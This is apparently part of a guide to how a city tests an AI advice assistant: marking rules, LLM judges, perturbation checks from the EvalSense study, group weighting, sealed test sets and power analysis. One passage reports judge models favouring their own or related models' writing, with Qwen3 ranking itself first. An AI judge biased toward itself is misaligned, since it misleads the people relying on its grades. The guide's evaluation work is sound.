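Each item needs a short marking rule that two people would apply the same way. For the resident whose locks are about to be changed, a correct answer gives the emergency housing number, tells her to call today and doesn't send her to the ordinary form. If a question can't be answered without knowing the household's income, an answer that asks for it counts as correct. Two advisers separately mark the same 50 development answers, and the city rewrites any rule they disagree on.

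An LLM judge will mark most of the answers, and the wording of its prompt can affect the results. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 differently worded prompts for comparing four models of similar ability, and the models' ranking changed with 36% of them. The city therefore keeps the judge's prompt fixed too.

One way to check a judge is to damage some answers deliberately and see whether its scores fall. Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, describe software from work at NHS England that automates this. They used 120 conversations between doctors and patients, from which a model has to write a clinical note. They had a model produce three versions of each note, one reworded without changing the meaning, one with minor changes to the content and one with major changes. They then measured how closely each grader's scores followed the level of damage, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.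 These are seven of the 13 graders:

| Grader | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B as judge, detailed instructions | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, detailed instructions | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.1 8B answering questions about the note | 0.982 |
| Qwen3 14B as judge, brief instructions | 0.967 |
| Qwen3 14B as judge, detailed instructions | 0.924 |
| BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the texts | 0.431 |
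| ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference note | 0.049 |

ROUGE-2 probably did so badly because a harmless rewording changes many word pairs, while a dangerous dose error may change only one or two. More detailed instructions didn't always help, since Qwen3 did worse with them.

A judge can pass this check and still favour one model's writing, because damaged copies of the same note can't reveal such a preference. When the graders compared six models, Qwen3 14B ranked itself first with both sets of instructions, and Gemma 3 27B ranked a Gemma model first with both. Favouritism may not explain Gemma's result, because both question-based graders, which ran on Llama, also ranked a Gemma model first. EvalSense includes a guide that suggests grading methods for a task and lists the risks that the chosen methods don't cover.

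The city makes its own altered copies of 40 approved answers. One copy is harmlessly reworded, another gives the wrong deadline, and a third omits the emergency number. A usable judge accepts the first and rejects the other two. But the assistant's real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, so advisers also have to mark a sample of real answers.

They should do this within each group, because the same judge can overestimate accuracy in one group and underestimate it in another. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 60% of urgent answers are correct, it will accept 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 65%, of them. If 92% of eligibility answers are correct, it will accept 89%. The judge makes the group where errors are most dangerous look 5 points better than it is, even though it agrees with the advisers on 89% of urgent answers.

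The network mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses people's marks to correct this kind of error. In the simplest version, the tester subtracts people's average mark on the sample from the judge's, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on all the answers. The city does this for three groups and has advisers mark every urgent answer.

### 6. Divide the budget

The city can spend its money on more items, more repeats of each item or more wordings. An item costs about £10, mostly for the adviser who works out the correct answer, while running and marking one more answer costs about 10p. For a fixed budget, the most precise score comes from this number of repeats:

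```
Repeats = √( (cost of an item / cost of an answer) × (variance within items / variance between items) )
```

If a pilot shows that the variance within items is a quarter of the variance between them, the best number of runs per item is √(100 × 0.25), or five. For £4,200 the city can run 400 items five times or 416 items once, and the first option's margin of error is only about 7% narrower.

Repeated runs are more useful for finding items that fail occasionally. The Princeton researchers also ran each task five times, and they point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time.

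The city needs few extra wordings for the overall score. It has only one system prompt, so there is no variance between templates to measure, and the messages in the log are already worded differently from one another. But it writes five rewordings of each urgent item, because a wrong answer caused by unlucky wording could do the most harm there. These 400 extra answers cost £40, and the city reports them separately.

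The city then divides the 400 items among the groups. Matching the traffic would mean 220 items on eligibility, 100 on documents, 60 on appeals and 20 on urgent cases. The city instead chooses 120, 100, 100 and 80, because 20 items would provide very little information about performance on urgent cases.

To check whether 80 urgent items are enough, the city does a power analysis, as the network advises. This calculates how likely a test is to detect what the tester is looking for. Under the city's rules, the assistant fails an item if any of the five answers to it is unsafe, and it passes the test if it fails at most three of the 80 items. An assistant that fails on 10% of urgent cases would pass only 3.5% of the time, and one that fails on 2% would pass 92% of the time. One that fails on 5% meets the city's standard but would pass only 43% of the time. The city accepts this because if it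 wrongly rejects the assistant, staff keep handling urgent cases, as they do now.

### 7. Seal the items that will decide

The developers can read the 200 development items and use them to improve the assistant. A colleague outside the team keeps the 400 test items and runs them only when there is a decision to make. If one resident sent several similar messages, the city puts them all in the same set.

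The network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 600 items, this split would leave the city only 120 to 180 for the final test. If a fifth of those were urgent, the score on urgent items would have a margin of error of 16 to 20 percentage points. The city therefore keeps two thirds of its items for the final test.

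Before opening the sealed set, the city debugs the test on development items. Manik and Wang found that their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 items they used. A program that always answered A would have scored 100% before they shuffled the options and 23.8% after. A few lines of code would catch this fault by counting how often the correct answer appears in each position.

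### 8. Weight the results and check each group

The city runs the sealed items and gets these results:

| Group | Share of traffic | Items | Accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 55% | 120 | 0.92 | ±5 points |
| Documents | 25% | 100 | 0.88 | ±6 points |
| Appeals | 15% | 100 | 0.75 | ±8 points |
| Urgent | 5% | 80 | 0.60 | ±11 points |

The traffic-weighted score is:

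```
0.55 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.8685, or 86.9%
```

The raw average over the 400 items is 80.4%. This is 6.5 points lower than the traffic-weighted average because urgent cases make up 20% of the test but only 5% of the traffic. Reporting the raw average would therefore understate how well the model handles the city's actual traffic.

The margin of error for the weighted score uses the squares of the shares:

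```
Standard error = √( Σ share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / items ) = 0.0174
95% margin = 1.96 × 0.0174 = 0.034, or ±3.4 points
```

This formula is slightly cautious because it treats the five answers to an item as a single observation. With the variances from the pilot, the margin would be ±3.1 points. Neither figure includes the uncertainty added by correcting the judge's marks. If the city had matched its sample to the traffic, the margin would have been ±3.2 points overall but ±21 for urgent cases. The city therefore gave up very little overall precision to halve the uncertainty for urgent cases, where mistakes are most serious.

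The whole interval, from 83.5% to 90.3%, is above the 80% pass mark, but urgent cases could hardly have changed that. The assistant would have scored 83.9% with every urgent case wrong and 88.9% with every one right. An update could also raise the score while making the assistant more dangerous. If accuracy rose from 92% to 96% on eligibility but fell from 60% to 40% on urgent cases, the overall score would increase by 1.2 points.

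The urgent group therefore needs its own pass mark. Even if the city gave urgent cases more weight in the average to reflect the harm they can cause, good answers about documents would still offset bad answers about evictions, and those good answers don't help a family that loses its home.

The assistant clearly fails the urgent test, since even the top of the interval is 71%. It got 240 of the 400 urgent answers right, so at most 48 of the 80 items can have been right all five times. At least 32 items therefore failed, and the limit was three.

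The city therefore launches the assistant for the other three groups, where its weighted score is 88.3%, and sends urgent messages to staff. It now has to test the program that recognises urgent messages. If that program misses one in ten and the city receives 10,000 messages a month, about 50 people in urgent situations will still reach the assistant every month.

### 9. Refresh the set as use changes

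Every three months, the city labels a new random sample of messages and updates the traffic shares. It can then recalculate the score without running the assistant again. For example, if a cold winter doubled urgent cases to 10% of messages and eligibility fell to 50%, the score would fall from 86.9% to 85.3%.

The correct answers change over time, as well as the questions. When the city raises an income limit, advisers have to correct every item that depends on it, or the test will mark up-to-date answers wrong. When the assistant gains a new feature, such as reading photographs of letters, experts have to write the items for it until real requests arrive.

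The city also replaces a quarter of the sealed items each time and moves the replaced items to the development set. Before switching to the new version of the test, it runs the same frozen assistant on both versions. If the assistant scores 86.9% on the old version and 84% on the new one, the difference comes from the items or from chance, so the city shouldn't report it as a decline in the assistant.

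### Comparing results with other organisations

A private test can't show whether the city's assistant is better than its neighbour's. If the neighbour reports 91% on its own test, its assistant may be better or its questions may be easier.

Both cities can run a small public anchor set under the same rules, which makes some comparison possible. The set could contain questions that don't depend on local rules, such as how to read a payslip, and some of these could come from BenchHub or a similar collection. But a small set can reveal only large differences. Suppose the city scores 82% on 100 anchor items and its neighbour scores 74%, and on 20 of the items only one of the two is right. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 8.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

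Both cities could also run the same reference model on their private tests. If that model scored 70% on one and 80% on the other, the second test would probably be easier, at least for that model.

Anchor items can leak into training data if they are public, but a neutral body could prevent this by keeping them secret. NIST started a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme provides. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will first focus on models that process images as well as text, so it wouldn't yet help the city choose a text assistant.

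Even with these additions, nobody can rank the two cities' assistants on the work each actually does. Outsiders also have to trust questions they can't see. The city can publish its method, group sizes, scoring rules and retired items, and let an independent auditor read the rest.

### Tuning to the test

Even on a private test, developers can inflate a score by trying several versions on the sealed items and picking the best, just as they can by picking the best of several templates. If ten versions were equally good and half of the variance in their scores were common to all ten, the winner would on average appear 1.9 points better than it is. The colleague who holds the sealed items should record every run, so that readers know how many attempts came before the published score.

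Tuning to a private test does less harm than tuning to a public benchmark if the items closely resemble real use, because getting better at such items is the goal. The gap between scores on development items and sealed items shows how much of the improvement carries over. If the assistant scored 94% on development items and 87% on sealed ones, with the groups weighted the same way, the developers would have reason to suspect they had fitted it to particular questions.

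But a small gap doesn't prove that the test is representative. Both sets come from the same log and the same advisers, so they miss the same things. If nobody who reads only Somali ever used the web chat, neither set will include questions from those people.

### What a small team can afford

The city spent about £6,000 on its 600 items and about £200 on its final run. A small charity might not be able to afford that, but it can test in stages and stop early if the results are bad. The network likewise recommends small runs before a full one.

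With the city's standard for urgent cases, a team could start with 20 urgent items and stop if five or more fail. This rule would wrongly stop an assistant that only just meets the 90% standard about 4% of the time, and would stop one that fails on 40% of urgent cases 95% of the time. The first stage costs about £210. It can't make a dangerous assistant more likely to pass, because any assistant that gets through it must still pass the full 80-item test.

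If a team can build an evaluation set of only 50 items and samples them in proportion to traffic, its margin of error will be about 9 points at 87% accuracy. That is precise enough to notice that a new prompt has broken the assistant, but not to choose between two good models.

Even with staged sampling, ruling out rare failures takes many test items. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of urgent cases fail, a team needs to test about 300 urgent items without a failure. The city's 3,000 logged messages included only about 150 urgent ones, so even a well-funded team might have to keep people on urgent cases while it collects more.
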